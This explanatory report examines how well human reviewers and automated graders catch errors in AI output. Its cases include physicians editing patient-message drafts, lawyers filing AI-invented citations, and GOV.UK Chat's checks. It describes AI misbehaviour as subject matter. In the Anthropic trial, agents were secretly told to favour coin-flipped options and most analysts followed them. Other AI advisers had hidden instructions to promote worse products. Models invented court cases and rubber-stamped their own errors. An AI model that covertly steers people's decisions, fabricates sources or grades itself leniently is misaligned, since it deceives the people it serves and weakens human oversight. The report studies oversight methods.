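In *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*, Biro and colleagues (2025) tested how well physicians catch errors in drafts. According to PcMED Project's *Do Physicians Correctly Identify Errors in AI Generated Responses*, 20 primary care physicians from 13 clinical sites around Baltimore and Washington were asked to edit and "send" AI-drafted replies to 18 patient messages in a simulation. Four of the drafts contained errors.

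Medical Economics' *Pros and cons of AI patient portal messages* describes the four drafts. One misspelt a medicine's name, and another gave outdated advice on COVID-19 vaccination. A third failed to treat the signs of a possible blood clot as urgent. The fourth offered general advice about stomach viruses for a child with textbook signs of diabetic ketoacidosis, a life-threatening complication of diabetes.

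epocrates' *AI tools help draft patient messages but may introduce critical errors* (2025) reports that, for each error, 13 to 15 of the 20 physicians failed to address it sufficiently. Only five noticed the diabetic emergency, and only one corrected all four drafts.

Seven to nine of the 20 physicians (35% to 45%) sent each flawed draft unedited. Thirteen to 15 left the error in, so another four to eight must have edited the draft without properly fixing the error. These physicians had engaged with the text enough to change it, so not reading is only part of the problem.

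In a survey afterwards, 90% of the physicians said they trusted the AI's performance and 75% considered the drafts safe to use. Biro and colleagues suggest that the 14 sound drafts may have made the physicians less vigilant, and that physicians may be so overworked that they eagerly adopt anything that might reduce their workload.

If 800 of the benefits office's 10,000 letters were flawed and its employees did as well as these physicians, 520 to 600 flawed letters would go out, including 280 to 360 that employees had approved unchanged.

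These figures are only a rough guide. With 20 physicians, the number of flawed letters could range from about 350 to 710 by chance alone. The physicians answered invented messages and might have taken more care with real patients. A benefits letter is also easier to check than a diagnosis in some respects, since an employee can look up the deadline. On the other hand, errors were more common in the experiment than in the office (four drafts in 18, or 22%, compared with 8%), which probably made them easier to catch. The experiment had no group that wrote replies without drafts, so it cannot show how many physicians would have missed the diabetic emergency anyway.

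The reported results also leave out how often physicians introduced a mistake into a good draft, the equivalent of a false override. If the office's employees caught 30% of flawed letters but put a mistake into 2% of the sound ones, they would correct 240 letters and damage 184. Their 500 hours of reading would reduce the number of flawed letters sent only from 800 to 744.

### What happens in hospital inboxes

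Most of the evidence on drafts comes from hospitals, because they have used AI to draft replies to patients since 2023. In an early experiment that year, six cancer physicians answered questions from fictitious patients and then edited drafts by GPT-4 (Chen, Guevara and colleagues, 2024, *The effect of using a large language model*). The physicians judged that the unedited draft risked severe harm in 11 of 156 assessments (7.1%), and death in one. Most of the harmful drafts misjudged how urgent the situation was. Current models should do better than this 2023 model.

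How the physicians edited the drafts may matter more today. Their own replies averaged 34 words, GPT-4's drafts 169 and the edited drafts 160. The edited drafts were also much closer in content to GPT-4's drafts than to the physicians' own replies. That may be harmless when more than one reply would be acceptable. But GPT-4's drafts were less likely than the physicians' own replies to tell patients to come in for an examination, so some patients might not have been told to come in because their physician started from a draft.

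In live use, clinicians have often ignored the drafts. *A systematic review of early evidence on generative AI* (Hu, Guo and colleagues, 2025) covers several pilots in which clinicians used between 12% and 36% of drafts. In one, they used only 2.6% of drafts with minimal edits or none. *Utilization of Generative AI-drafted Responses for Managing Patient-Provider Communication* (2025) followed 75 staff at a New York health system, who used 19.4% of drafts. The AI also drafted replies to the 80% of messages that nobody answered, which gave staff more to read, but replies still went out 6.76% faster.

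The Dutch hospital measured the work in more detail. Over 16 weeks in 2024, 100 clinicians sent 919 replies. They started from the draft in 58% of cases, but kept a substantial part of it (a word match of at least 10%) in only 43% of those, or about a quarter of all replies. The hospital's software logged how long each stage took:

| How the clinician replied | Before starting the reply | Writing | Total |
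|---|---|---|---|
| Started from a blank page | 34 s | 88 s | 157 s |
| Used the draft and kept at least 10% | 53 s | 74 s | 153 s |
| Used the draft and kept less than 10% | 54 s | 100 s | 171 s |

The figures are medians, so the stages don't add up to the totals. Clinicians who kept much of the draft wrote for 14 seconds less than those who started from a blank page, but took 19 seconds longer to begin, presumably because they were reading the draft, and their total time was about the same. Those who discarded most of the draft took the longest. Clinicians chose when to use a draft, so the messages in each row may have differed in difficulty. But *AI-Generated Draft Replies Integrated Into Health Records and Physicians’ Electronic Communication*, a study of 122 physicians in San Diego, also found that reading time rose and reply time did not change.

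Drafts may help even when they don't save time. In a pilot that Hu and colleagues review, clinicians saved no time but reported a lower workload and less exhaustion. Drafts can save time on other documents. In *Eliminating Nonvalue-Added Tasks in Health Care*, a small orthopaedic study, physicians took 55 seconds to edit an AI-written note and 81 seconds to write one themselves. By contrast, *For the record* cites simulations in which clinicians needed an average of 4.5 minutes to edit each note.

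Most of the pilots used GPT-4, which is now several generations old. *Retrospective Comparison of Radiation Oncology Patient Message Responses* (2026) found that two systems run by a hospital wrote better replies to 51 messages than the drafting tool from Epic, a large supplier of health records software. Clinicians also thought the hospital's drafts would need less editing, but they still had occasional concerns about the medical advice. The study concludes that a human must review each reply.

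None of these live studies measures how often reviewers catch errors in the drafts. Bootsma-Robroeks and colleagues interpret the varied edits as a sign of safe use, but they compared wording and time and did not check whether the sent replies were correct. Clinicians may also ignore the draft, whereas every letter at the benefits office starts as an AI draft.

### How much of a draft would a clinician change?

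*How Much Would a Clinician Edit This Draft?* (Seegmiller, Gatto and colleagues, 2026) tried to measure the editing burden on a larger scale. No clinician edited the AI drafts. Instead, a language model compared each draft with a reply that a clinician had written without seeing it, and counted the sentences that the clinician would have to delete or add to turn the draft into that reply. The researchers used about 144,000 conversations between patients and clinicians to train models and tested the drafts on 700 messages, 100 of them partly synthetic. Dartmouth College, which presented the study in July 2026, states that the researchers analysed 146,000 conversations and that physicians may spend more time editing AI drafts than they would need to write replies themselves, which is a broader claim than the paper supports.

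The resulting score combines two shares. *Precision* (*P*) is the share of the draft that the clinician could keep, and *recall* (*R*) is the share of the clinician's own reply that the draft already covers:

Edit score = 2*PR*/(*P* + *R*)

Suppose the AI drafts a ten-sentence letter. The employee would have written five sentences, two of which match the draft. Precision is 20% (two of ten), recall is 40% (two of five) and the edit score is about 27%. Seegmiller and colleagues treat the score as the share of editing work that the draft saves. The best models scored 25% to 26%.

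For comparison, when the researchers used one clinician's reply as a draft for another, the score was only 24%. Clinicians word their replies differently and include different things, so even a good draft would score low. The measure also assumes that clinicians would edit a draft until it matched what they would have written themselves. Chen and colleagues found that physicians instead mostly stayed close to the draft. Clinicians may therefore edit much less than the Dartmouth scores imply, and some of the edits they skip may be important.

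In the study, clinicians asked about symptoms in 36% of their replies, but models without special adaptation did so in only 2% of their drafts. Those models offered a medical assessment in 89% of drafts, while clinicians did so in 34% of replies. The models tended to answer when a clinician would first have asked a question. Training and instructions built around such themes raised the share of drafts with symptom questions to between 26% and 29%, so better systems can correct part of this omission before a reviewer sees the draft.

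Tim Burdick, a family physician and co-author, guesses that a draft saves clinicians much effort only if they change less than 30% of it. Physicians he works with report saving about a quarter of their time on shorter messages. The team has not yet measured how long editing takes.

### When a signature is the safeguard

Lawyers sign what they file in court, and the signature makes them responsible for it. In *Mata v. Avianca* (2023), two New York lawyers filed a document citing at least six court decisions that ChatGPT had invented. When challenged, they submitted copies of the decisions, which ChatGPT had also written. The judge fined them and their firm $5,000.

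Damien Charlotin, a researcher in Paris, keeps a database of such cases. Bloomberg Government's *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (2025) put the total at 712 in December 2025. The total had reached 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to Robert's *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (2026). Most of the cases involve people who represent themselves, but Hicks reports that more than 800 involve licensed lawyers.

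The problem may now be shrinking. Charlotin logged 462 cases in the first quarter of 2026, 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. He attributes the decline largely to better AI models and tools. The drop may be smaller than it looks, because cases can take time to reach the database. Of the 2,334 cases, 944 are from before 2026, over 200 more than the database held in December 2025. The counts for recent quarters will probably grow in the same way.

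Charlotin explains that the *AI Hallucination Cases* database mainly covers cases in which a court found or implied that somebody had relied on invented material. It leaves out errors that lawyers corrected before filing and errors that nobody has noticed, so its numbers can't be used to calculate what share of errors lawyers catch. Charlotin thinks the number of cases is small, all things considered.

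Individual cases show that a person can sign a draft without checking it. Law360's *2 Attys Fined For AI Citation Errors But Local Counsel Spared* reports on a Delaware filing that cited authorities AI had invented. The local lawyer had received the filing at the last minute but took responsibility for its errors. The judge found that all three lawyers had broken professional rules, but fined only the other two. The Jerusalem Post's *New Mexico court fines lawyer for ChatGPT use in murder conviction appeal* reports that a lawyer filed an appeal containing police testimony that ChatGPT had invented.

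Police officers also sign documents that courts rely on. Bot Mutiny's *England and Wales Courts* (2026), which summarises a Guardian report, describes an officer who gave Microsoft's Copilot a transcript of a mother's interviews and asked for a victim statement that would achieve the highest sentence and make the judge weep. Appeal judges wrote that no police officer should ever prepare a witness statement in this way. The officer responsible for checking the text had asked the AI to exaggerate, so the officer's approval offered little protection.

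Scientific papers have a similar safeguard, since authors put their names to the text and its references. Yin (2026), in *LLM hallucinations in the wild*, checked 111 million references in 2.5 million papers and conservatively estimated that 146,932 references in 2025 alone were to nonexistent works. Authors had let these through, and moderators and journals caught only a fraction.

An invented citation is among the easiest errors to catch, because anyone can look it up. Hicks describes the checks that other legal errors need. Someone has to read a real case carefully to tell whether it supports the argument, and they need a database that tracks later rulings to tell whether a court has overturned it. Only a lawyer who knows the client and the case can spot a concession that hurts the client. As AI models invent fewer cases, a larger share of the remaining errors will be of these harder kinds,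 and a lawyer who only looks up citations will miss them.

### A newsroom where the writer checks

*I have a front-row seat to Norway’s cutting-edge AI newsroom experiment* (Trattner, 2026) describes a more encouraging example. VG, Norway's largest newspaper, uses an AI to suggest headlines and search terms for about 200 articles a day. A second model checks the suggestions, and in October 2026 it rejected about one in six across the newsrooms that use the system. A journalist then checks the rest, and in some newsrooms an editor does too.

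At Bergens Tidende, a regional newspaper, a reporter writes each story and an AI writes a short version of it. That reporter checks the short version, and then an editor does. Jan Stian Vold, an editor there, estimates that the reporter's check takes between a few seconds and two minutes, compared with three to five minutes to write the short version by hand. The editor's check adds a minute or two. Vold guesses that one short version in ten needs a fix, usually because of clumsy grammar or a missing main point. As far as the newspaper knows, it has never published a critical mistake in one.

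These are one editor's estimates, and nobody has tested how many errors the reporters miss. Trattner also discloses that the newspaper and its owner help fund the research centre he directs. But his explanation is convincing. The reporter already knows what the story says and which point matters most, so a missing point stands out. An employee who didn't handle the claim would first have to find out what the letter should contain.

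Evidence from dictation supports the same conclusion. *For the record* reports that human review cut clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6% to 7.8%. The reviewer can compare such notes with a definite original, which is what the speaker said.

The benefits office could apply this by asking the caseworker who refused the claim to check the letter. She knows why she refused the claim and would probably notice if the letter gave a different reason. She might not notice a wrong deadline, though, because she didn't have to think about the deadline when deciding the claim.

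### What edit rates and times can show

Most drafting software can record how often and how much employees change drafts, and how long they take. Managers may be tempted to use these figures as evidence that the review works.

The *edit rate*, the share of drafts that employees change, can greatly exceed the catch rate. In the experiment by Biro and colleagues, physicians edited 55% to 65% of the flawed drafts but corrected only 25% to 35%. Measuring the size of the edits doesn't solve the problem, because size has little to do with importance:

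| Change to a benefits letter | Size of the edit | Effect on accuracy |
|---|---|---|
| Corrects the appeal deadline from 14 days to 28 | One number | Removes an error |
| Rewrites the opening in a warmer tone | 40 words | None |
| Adds a missing sentence on emergency payments | 15 words | Repairs an omission |
| Replaces the correct income limit with last year's | One number | Adds an error |

Brinsa's *Fake Law Doesn't Need a Fake Case* describes a real lawyer, the chair of his firm's AI subcommittee, who learned that his court filing contained invented quotations. He corrected the filing by deleting the quotation marks, but he didn't fix his errors about the cases.

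Published measures have similar limits. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* points out that text similarity scores usually give one total per note and don't show what clinicians changed. The "words adjusted" figure in the Dutch study is cruder. It compares only the lengths of the draft and the reply, so it would be zero if a clinician replaced every sentence with a different one of the same length.

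Even detailed counts of edits can be ambiguous. In *Evaluation of an AI Scribe Tool in the Emergency Department*, which covered 248 notes, doctors added a median of 50 words per note and deleted a median of zero. The drafts may have contained few errors, or the doctors may have added what they remembered from seeing the patients but seldom deleted what was already there. A falling edit rate is as ambiguous as a low override rate, since it could result from better drafts or from less checking.

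The time an employee spends on a draft is better evidence that she failed to check it than that she checked it well. If she approves a 300-word letter in ten seconds, she has not read it. If she takes three minutes, she may have compared it with the file, polished the wording or been interrupted by a phone call. To find out whether drafts save time, the office would also have to include the time spent on drafts that employees discard and on drafts that nobody needed.

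The office could learn more from its records by sorting a sample of edits by whether they changed a fact, added something missing or only altered the wording. If employees change the tone of half the letters but almost never change a date or an amount, either the AI gets dates and amounts right or nobody is checking them. The office could find out which by deliberately putting wrong dates and amounts in some drafts and seeing whether employees correct them.

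## Analyses done jointly with an AI agent

The benefits office can plant a wrong date in a letter because it knows the right one, but other work has no single right answer to compare with. Suppose the office has begun phoning claimants to help them with their forms, and an analyst has to work out whether the calls are worth the money. She uses an *AI agent*, a system that carries out a task in many steps, here by writing code, running it and suggesting what to do next. She could judge the calls by how many forms arrive complete or how many claims the office decides correctly. She could compare claimants who got a call with those who didn't, or this year's claims with last year's. Competent analysts could defend any of these choices, and each might lead to a different conclusion.

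The catch rate cannot measure her review of such choices, because neither option is an error. A useful test is whether she would have approved the opposite choice if the agent had proposed it. If so, her approval adds no second judgement to the agent's, although her name on the report implies that it does. Anthropic's *How AI agents shape experts’ judgment calls* (2026) describes the usual assumption as being that the agent computes and advises while the expert still makes the important decisions.

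### A coin flip behind the advice

Herdagdelen, Joren and Tamkin tested that assumption in October 2026. Their paper, *Who's Aligned to Whom?*, describes a randomised trial with 50 practitioners of causal inference, the branch of statistics that estimates what effect something has had. The participants worked with Claude Code, a coding agent made by Anthropic, which also ran the study. They had data on a fictional farming cooperative that subsidised an advisory service for its members. The board would keep the service if it raised productivity by about 3% to 4%. According to 新智元's *现实版“思想钢印”！Anthropic惊悚实验曝光，86%顶尖专家关键决策被AI控制* (2026), a Chinese news report, about 40% of members had joined the service, and the board had not defined productivity.

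Each analyst therefore had to make four choices before recommending whether to extend the service or end it. Turner (2026), in *AI advice and expert judgment*, lists the options:

| Decision | One defensible option | The other |
|---|---|---|
| Measure of productivity | Crop yield per hectare | Yield per unit of operating cost |
| Method of comparison | Compare how much enrolled and other farms changed over time | Compare their levels of productivity, adjusting for other differences |
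| Farms to cover | Those that enrolled | All members |
| Weight of each farm | Every farm counts equally | Larger producers count more |

Each choice could move the estimate by several percentage points, enough to carry it across the board's threshold. For example, if advice raised yields by 5% and costs by 3%, yield per hectare would meet the threshold, but yield per unit of cost would rise by only about 2% and miss it. Four choices with two options each allow 16 analyses, and the board would normally see one of them.

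A coin flip determined which option the agent would favour for each participant and each decision. Its instructions were to make the best honest case for that option without altering the data, and to change its position if the data clearly contradicted it. Participants did not know any of this.

The analysts chose the option the agent favoured 86% of the time across the four analytical decisions, compared with the 50% expected if its advice had no influence. They were 72 percentage points more likely to choose an option when the agent favoured it than when it favoured the alternative. In at least 72% of these decisions, then, the analyst would have chosen differently if the coin toss had made the agent favour the other option.

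Herdagdelen and colleagues had specified four effects to measure. The p-value is the probability of a result at least this extreme if the agent's lean made no difference:

| Outcome | Effect of the agent's lean | p-value |
|---|---|---|
| Choosing an option in the four analytical decisions | +72 points | Below 0.001 |
| Abandoning a position already taken | +53 points | Below 0.001 |
| Choosing the final recommendation | +17 points | 0.069 |
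| Recommending a policy that conflicts with one's own estimate | +23 points | 0.110 |

The effect on the final recommendation was smaller and not statistically significant, but the agent could also influence the recommendation through the earlier choices. In an unplanned analysis, the leans on those four choices alone correctly predicted 82% of the recommendations to extend or end the service, compared with 61% for always guessing the more common recommendation. A manager who examined only the recommendation would therefore miss the agent's influence on the earlier choices.

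The analysts' own accounts also revealed little of this influence. They remembered most of their decisions accurately, and 52% rated the recommendation as more their own than the agent's. When asked to justify their choices, 77% repeated at least one of the agent's arguments, sometimes almost word for word, but only 15% mentioned the agent in any answer. The others may have been aware of its influence, since people explaining a choice usually give their reasons without saying where they came from. Even so, an organisation cannot use written justifications to find out who made the decision. It cannot use confidence either, because analysts who always followed the agent were as confident in their recommendation as everyone else, according to KIberblick's *Fachleute folgen dem Agenten, ohne es zu merken* (2026), a German account of the study.

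### Better work, less independence

IT之家's *AI悄悄“带偏”专家* (2026) reports that 6% of the analyses done with the AI agent had serious flaws in their methods or code, compared with 55% of those done without AI. The median time was 65 minutes with the agent and 90 minutes without AI.

Only 11 people worked without the agent, so the percentages correspond to six flawed analyses out of 11 without it and three out of 50 with it. A gap this wide is unlikely to be chance. However, 新智元 reports that these 11 had chosen not to use AI, so they may have differed from the others in skill or in how they worked. The coin flips make the evidence on influence much stronger than the evidence on quality. Even so, an office that banned agents to protect its analysts' independence might get more flawed analyses.

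*Impact of Expertise and Trust on AI-assisted Work* (2026) describes 20 professionals who used the same agent on a data-science test that a large US company gives job applicants. Those who delegated more to the agent completed more of the test but were more likely to produce invalid solutions. Experts more often broke the task into parts and scrutinised the agent's output, so they finished less of the test.

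Expertise seemed to help less in the Anthropic trial, where none of research experience, education or self-rated skill reliably reduced the agent's influence. With 50 participants, the trial could have missed a moderate difference. But the two results are compatible, because an expert who looks closely can find what is wrong with invalid code but will find no fault in a defensible choice.

KIberblick reports the limitations that the researchers acknowledge. They explicitly told the agent to take a side, and they used only one task, with synthetic data. The participants knew the methods but not the subject, and just under a third had at most two years' experience as analysts. The researchers registered their analysis plan only after the first 17 participants had started.

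The 86% may be too high for people working in their own field, since an analyst who had worked with the cooperative for years would probably have firmer views on how to measure productivity. The instruction to take a side may also have made the agent more persuasive than usual. But the agent was not neutral without it either, choosing the same five options in 91% of runs.

### Did the analysts give way, or were they persuaded?

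On one reading, the analysts were persuaded by honest arguments. Both options were reasonable, the agent argued competently for one of them, and the analysts were new to farming, so taking its advice was sensible. Some analysts clearly had views of their own, but good arguments ought to change some minds. When the agent disagreed with a position they had already taken, they switched 60% of the time, compared with roughly 7% when it agreed.

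On the other reading, the analysts went along with the agent. In 39% of decisions they neither took a position nor asked about alternatives. The agent gave its view first in 77% of decisions, and the researchers suspect that many analysts had not yet formed their own. The agent also rarely explained why a competent expert might prefer the other option.

People who repeated the agent's arguments may have been persuaded by them, or may have gone along with the agent and used its arguments afterwards to justify doing so. Herdagdelen and colleagues do not determine which explanation is correct.

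A further experiment could help show whether analysts weigh the agent's arguments or just go along with its recommendation. One group would hear only which option the agent favours, a second would also hear good reasons for it, and a third would hear weak ones. If analysts weigh arguments, they should follow the agent much less often when its reasons are weak or missing. The MIT Solve experiment made part of this comparison. Adding reasons to GPT-4's recommendation barely raised agreement, which looks more like going along than weighing arguments. But those screeners worked against a short timer, while the analysts had about an hour.

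Researchers could also give the same analysts a similar dataset a few weeks later, without the agent. Analysts whom the agent had persuaded should make the same choices again and be able to say what would change their minds, while those who had only deferred to it would be less likely to do either. A larger trial could settle whether the agent leads people to recommend policies that their own estimates don't support. An analyst who estimates a gain of 1% and still recommends extending the service has probably deferred to the agent. The 23-point effect in the existing trial suggests that this happens, but it could be due to chance.

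People do follow advice with little merit. In an experiment by Sahand Sabour, June Liu and colleagues, described in Nonalgorithmic's *The AI steered them wrong and they still called it helpful* (2026), 233 people consulted AI advisers about everyday decisions, such as which fitness tracker to buy. Each decision had four options, one of which was the best by design. Advisers with hidden instructions to promote a worse option raised the odds that people preferred it by five to eight times. In the financial decisions, 79% to 87% of participants still called these advisers helpful, compared with 97.5% for a neutral adviser. Asking people whether an adviser was helpful is therefore a poor way to find out whether it steered them. The experiment does not show that Anthropic's analysts failed to think, because the advisers promoted things such as a product that did not exist, and people may have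 been persuaded by false claims.

The difference between the readings matters less for oversight than it seems to. Even if every analyst had listened carefully and been honestly persuaded, the coin would still have determined which case they heard, and most of them would have been just as persuaded by the other one. Their persuasion would show that they had thought about the choice, but not that their approval was an independent check on it.

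### Checking the agent's record

An organisation might instead ask someone to review what the agent did afterwards. Many agents keep a *trace*, a record that describes each step and often includes screenshots. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (Grunde-McLaughlin, Mozannar and colleagues, 2026) reports three studies, each with 12 participants, of how well people can use such records. The agent in these studies, Magentic-UI, operates a web browser for the user.

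In the first study, employees of a large technology company ran three tasks at the same time. Excluding attempts that timed out or had technical problems, the results were wrong in one of nine attempts to order a pizza, five of ten attempts to collect recipes, and ten of 12 attempts to work out how much a family would save with annual aquarium passes. The errors were small but spoiled the result. When one participant added two side dishes to the pizza order, the basket held three items according to the trace. The participant believed this, but it held only two. In most of the wrong recipe lists, the agent had never scrolled down to the section it needed, although the heading was visible on the screen.

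Participants found the traces long and repetitive, so the researchers tried three kinds of summary. People caught the fewest errors with a flowchart of the agent's process and the most with a summary that stated the task's requirements. The researchers then built a display that showed the requirements and the agent's assumptions.

People found errors faster with the new display, by 0.65 standard deviations, but their accuracy rose by only 0.18 standard deviations, which the researchers do not consider meaningful. People who missed an error with the new display were more confident that the agent was right than people who missed one with the old display, by 0.85 standard deviations. These figures are imprecise because there were only 12 participants, but measuring only speed and user confidence would have made the new display look like a success.

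People who accepted a wrong answer often justified it by saying the agent's process had been reasonable. But a sensible plan does not show that the agent carried out each step properly. A trace also tends to omit sources the agent never opened and choices that seemed too minor to raise with the user, which in a joint analysis could include the decision to measure yield per hectare. People missed errors even though most of these tasks had checkable answers, and they would probably find it harder to notice a reasonable choice the agent never mentioned.

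Reading all of an agent's output also takes too long. *How employment is changing at Anthropic* (Wilmers, Catipon and colleagues, 2026) estimates that even the company's non-technical employees would need half their working week to read everything their agents produce. Few employers use agents as heavily as Anthropic does, but any office that adopts them to save time will have to decide how much of the output to leave unread.

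### Three approvals from one model

In the trial, the researchers flipped a separate coin for each participant, so different people's agents favoured different options. In an ordinary office, everyone's agent may be the same model with the same preferences, so when an organisation asks for a second or third opinion on an important decision, those opinions may be swayed towards the same option.

A manager who receives matching reports from analysts using the same AI agent may take the match as confirmation, when the analysts have mostly repeated one model's choices. If analysts working alone would split evenly between two defensible options, three of them would all choose the same one 25% of the time. If all three use an agent that favours one option, and each follows it 86% of the time, they will agree about 64% of the time. The chance that two analysts agree on all of four such choices rises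 from about 6% to 33%. IT之家 reports that the researchers warn of this kind of false consensus, including in reviews of whether AI systems are safe.

In some fields, most researchers who use coding agents already use the same one. Anthropic's *Coding agents in the social sciences* (2026) reports a survey of 1,260 researchers, conducted in February and March. Only 20% regularly used coding agents, but 86% of those who did used Claude Code. Claude Code's true share may be lower, because Anthropic recruited the respondents for a study that offered access to its own product. Some also used other agents, and one product can run different models. But if most researchers in a field rely on one model, several published studies could agree on a result partly because the same model chose their method.

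Extra reviewers are still useful for finding plain mistakes, even if they all use the same agent, since one may notice a coding error that another missed. But if three analysts at the benefits office each ask the same agent how to judge the phone calls, and all three count completed forms, the office has learned which measure the agent tends to recommend. To learn what the analysts think, it would have to ask them before they use the agent.

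## Answers the system evaluates before release

On the benefits office's website, the grader is the only check on an answer before release. A grader built on the model that wrote the answer may repeat that model's mistake, just as analysts who consult the same agent may form the same opinion.

### A government chatbot, step by step

GOV.UK Chat, a British government chatbot, also evaluates its answers before release. It answers questions about subjects such as tax, benefits and visas, using only the guidance on the government's website. Government Digital Service's *Answers in seconds, 24/7* (2026) announced its launch in the government's app on 14 May 2026. Trendall's *AI chatbot fully integrated into GOV.UK app* (2026) reported that the app had 563,000 registered users that week, who could choose whether to use the chatbot.

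The system first examines the question. Software rejects it if it contains something like a phone or card number. A language model then sorts questions into types, such as greetings, requests for advice and questions that the guidance can answer. *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (Government Digital Service, 2026) also describes *guardrails*, automatic safety checks that block inappropriate questions at this stage. If a question is ambiguous, the system can ask what the user means.

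Next, the system searches a database for the passages closest in meaning to the question. The official record, *GOV.UK Chat* from the science and technology ministry (DSIT), describes a database of about 100,000 pages, split into roughly 700,000 passages. If the search picks the wrong page, the answer may accurately reflect its source and still be wrong for the person who asked.

Claude, Anthropic's language model, then writes an answer from those passages, with links to the pages. If the guidance covers only part of the question, the user gets a partial answer. The system then uses a language model again to check the answer for unwanted advice, language, tone and quality, and shows it to the user only if it passes. GOV.UK Chat cannot yet transfer the user to an employee when an answer fails, as some services do.

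The Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) reports that 90% of answers are accurate, up from 76% in the earliest tests, and that the chatbot answers 88% of the questions within its scope. If the 90% applies to the answers it gives, then of 100 such questions, about 79 get an accurate answer, nine get a wrong or incomplete one, and 12 get none. The nine inaccurate answers probably do more harm than the 12 unanswered questions, because people who get no answer know they have to look elsewhere. The accuracy standard is fairly strict, since many of the inaccurate answers dealt with only part of the question.

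These figures do not show what share of errors the final check stops, and DSIT does not report it. The team measures accuracy separately, using subject experts and automated tools. During the pilots, the guardrails stopped all 508 attempts to trick the chatbot into improper replies, but recognising such an attempt is a different task from noticing a wrong savings limit. LITRG, a British group focused on tax for people on low incomes, tested the chatbot and warned that even a confident answer is no substitute for the guidance itself.

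### How much a grader helps

Suppose the benefits office's AI gets 8% of its 10,000 answers wrong, and the grader flags 70% of the wrong answers and 5% of the right ones. It holds back 1,020 answers, of which 560 are wrong and 460 are right. The other 8,980 go out, and 240 of them (2.7%) are wrong.

Employees handle the held questions in the morning. If they correct 60% of the wrong answers and make 2% of the right ones wrong, they leave 224 errors and add nine. With the 240 errors already released, the total is about 473.

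| Check | Answers employees handle | Wrong among released answers | Wrong in all |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 8.0% | 800 |
| Grader that catches 35% of errors | 740 | 5.6% | 641 |
| Grader that catches 70% of errors | 1,020 | 2.7% | 473 |
| Employees read every answer | 10,000 | No release without review | 504 |

Using the better grader leaves slightly fewer errors than having employees read every answer, and takes about a tenth of the work. Employees don't review 8,740 of the correct answers, some of which they would have made wrong. But if the grader catches only 35% of the errors, 520 wrong answers go straight to claimants. At these rates, it has to catch about 64% of errors to match a full review by employees.

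Held questions, like claims with low scores, are probably harder than average, which would reduce the benefit. If employees corrected only half of the wrong answers to these questions, 529 errors would remain, more than with a full review. Holding answers would also make 460 claimants a month wait overnight for an answer that was already correct.

### Checking an answer against its sources

An office can build a grader in four main ways. It can ask the model that wrote the answer whether the answer is right, ask a second model to judge it, check each statement against the sources, or ask the first model the same question several times and see whether its answers agree.

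Checking each statement in an answer against a source suits an office whose answers should come from written rules. *RT4CHART* (Yu, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) describes a system that uses a language model to split an answer into single statements. The system compares each statement with sections of the source and then with the whole source, and labels it as supported, contradicted or absent. One unsupported statement is enough to flag the answer. If the office's AI writes that savings count above a certain limit and that a decision takes two weeks, the check might confirm the limit but find nothing in the rules about two weeks.

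Researchers have tested several graders on RAGTruth, a collection of AI answers written from source documents. People marked the passages in each answer that the source does not support.

| Grader | Faulty answers caught | Flags that were right |
|---|---|---|
| Statement-by-statement check | 92.0% | 78.1% |
| Commercial score for the whole answer | 60.8% | 89.4% |
| Agreement with ten repeated answers | 16.7% | 100% |
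| Detector trained on marked examples | 78.5% | 80.8% |
| Text matching, on answers to questions | 91.2% | 20.7% |

Yu and colleagues tested the statement check, the commercial score and repeated answers, correcting many of the original labels and adapting the rival methods to the task. Mulakkayala, van Stein and Plaat (2026) tested the trained detector in *Detecting and Repairing Hallucinations in Retrieval-Augmented Generation*, and *Zero Hallucination, by Construction* (2026) tested text matching. Both used the original labels, so the rows are only roughly comparable.

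A high catch rate means little without knowing how many flags were false alarms, because flagging every answer would catch every fault. Text matching caught 91% of the faulty answers to questions, but only about one in five of its flags were right. It did better on text written from database records, where 65% of its flags were right, presumably because software can look up a name or number more easily than it can follow a paraphrase.

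Flags also become less reliable when errors are rarer. In the study by Mulakkayala and colleagues, about 35% of the test answers were faulty, and 81% of the detector's flags were right. It caught 78.5% of the faulty answers and flagged 10% of the sound ones. At the benefits office, where only 8% of answers are wrong, a detector with the same rates would hold about 1,550 answers, of which only 41% would be wrong. It would release fewer errors than the grader assumed above, but employees would have 50% more questions to handle.

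Long answers cause more false alarms too. Suppose a statement-by-statement check wrongly flags 5% of correct statements. If its mistakes are independent, it will hold back 26% of six-statement answers that are entirely correct. To hold back only 5% of them, it would have to flag fewer than 0.9% of correct statements.

Agreement with a source is also easier to judge than correctness. *Unjamming Deferrals* (2026) describes a chatbot that answers students' questions about university policy. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 and human raters scored its answers from 0 to 2. For agreement with the retrieved text, the model's scores averaged 1.67 and the humans' averaged 1.63. For correctness, the averages were 1.44 and 1.24. Their scores for individual answers matched only slightly better than chance. A release rule based on the model's correctness scores would probably have let through answers that the humans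 considered wrong.

### When a model grades itself

Asking a model to check its own answer takes little effort, but the gains are small. *When Does Verification Pay Off?* (Lu, Teehan and colleagues, 2025) compared models grading their own answers, those of related models and those of unrelated ones, across 37 models and nine sets of problems. It measured the *verifier gain*, which is the accuracy of the accepted answers minus the accuracy of all answers. For the benefits office, the gain would be 5.3 points with the better grader and 2.4 with the weaker one.

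The gain from grading was smallest when models graded themselves and largest when they graded models from other families. Models that were better at solving the problems were also more likely to accept their own wrong answers. One likely reason is that they had already checked their work, so checking again would catch few additional errors. Phrases such as "let me check" appeared in 96% of the answers from Qwen3, a recent model family. Grading also helped more with mathematics and logic than with other tasks. These were open models of moderate size, and the largest current models may behave differently.

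Repeated answers have a weakness that follows from how the method works. Tan, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *Too Consistent to Detect*, separated errors that varied when they asked again from errors that the model repeated every time, in its main answer and 15 more. They tested four small models on science and trivia questions. The table shows the AUROC, where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss:

| Method | Errors that vary | Errors the model repeats |
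|---|---|---|
| Asking the model whether its answer is right | 0.67–0.85 | 0.53–0.75 |
| Agreement among repeated answers | 0.82–0.92 | 0.36–0.54 |

Checking whether answers agree is the better method for detecting errors that vary, but for repeated errors it is about as good as guessing, or worse. Among the models Tan, Sun and colleagues compared, the larger ones made far fewer varying errors but about as many repeated ones. If the office buys a larger model, checking for agreement may therefore catch a smaller share of the remaining errors.

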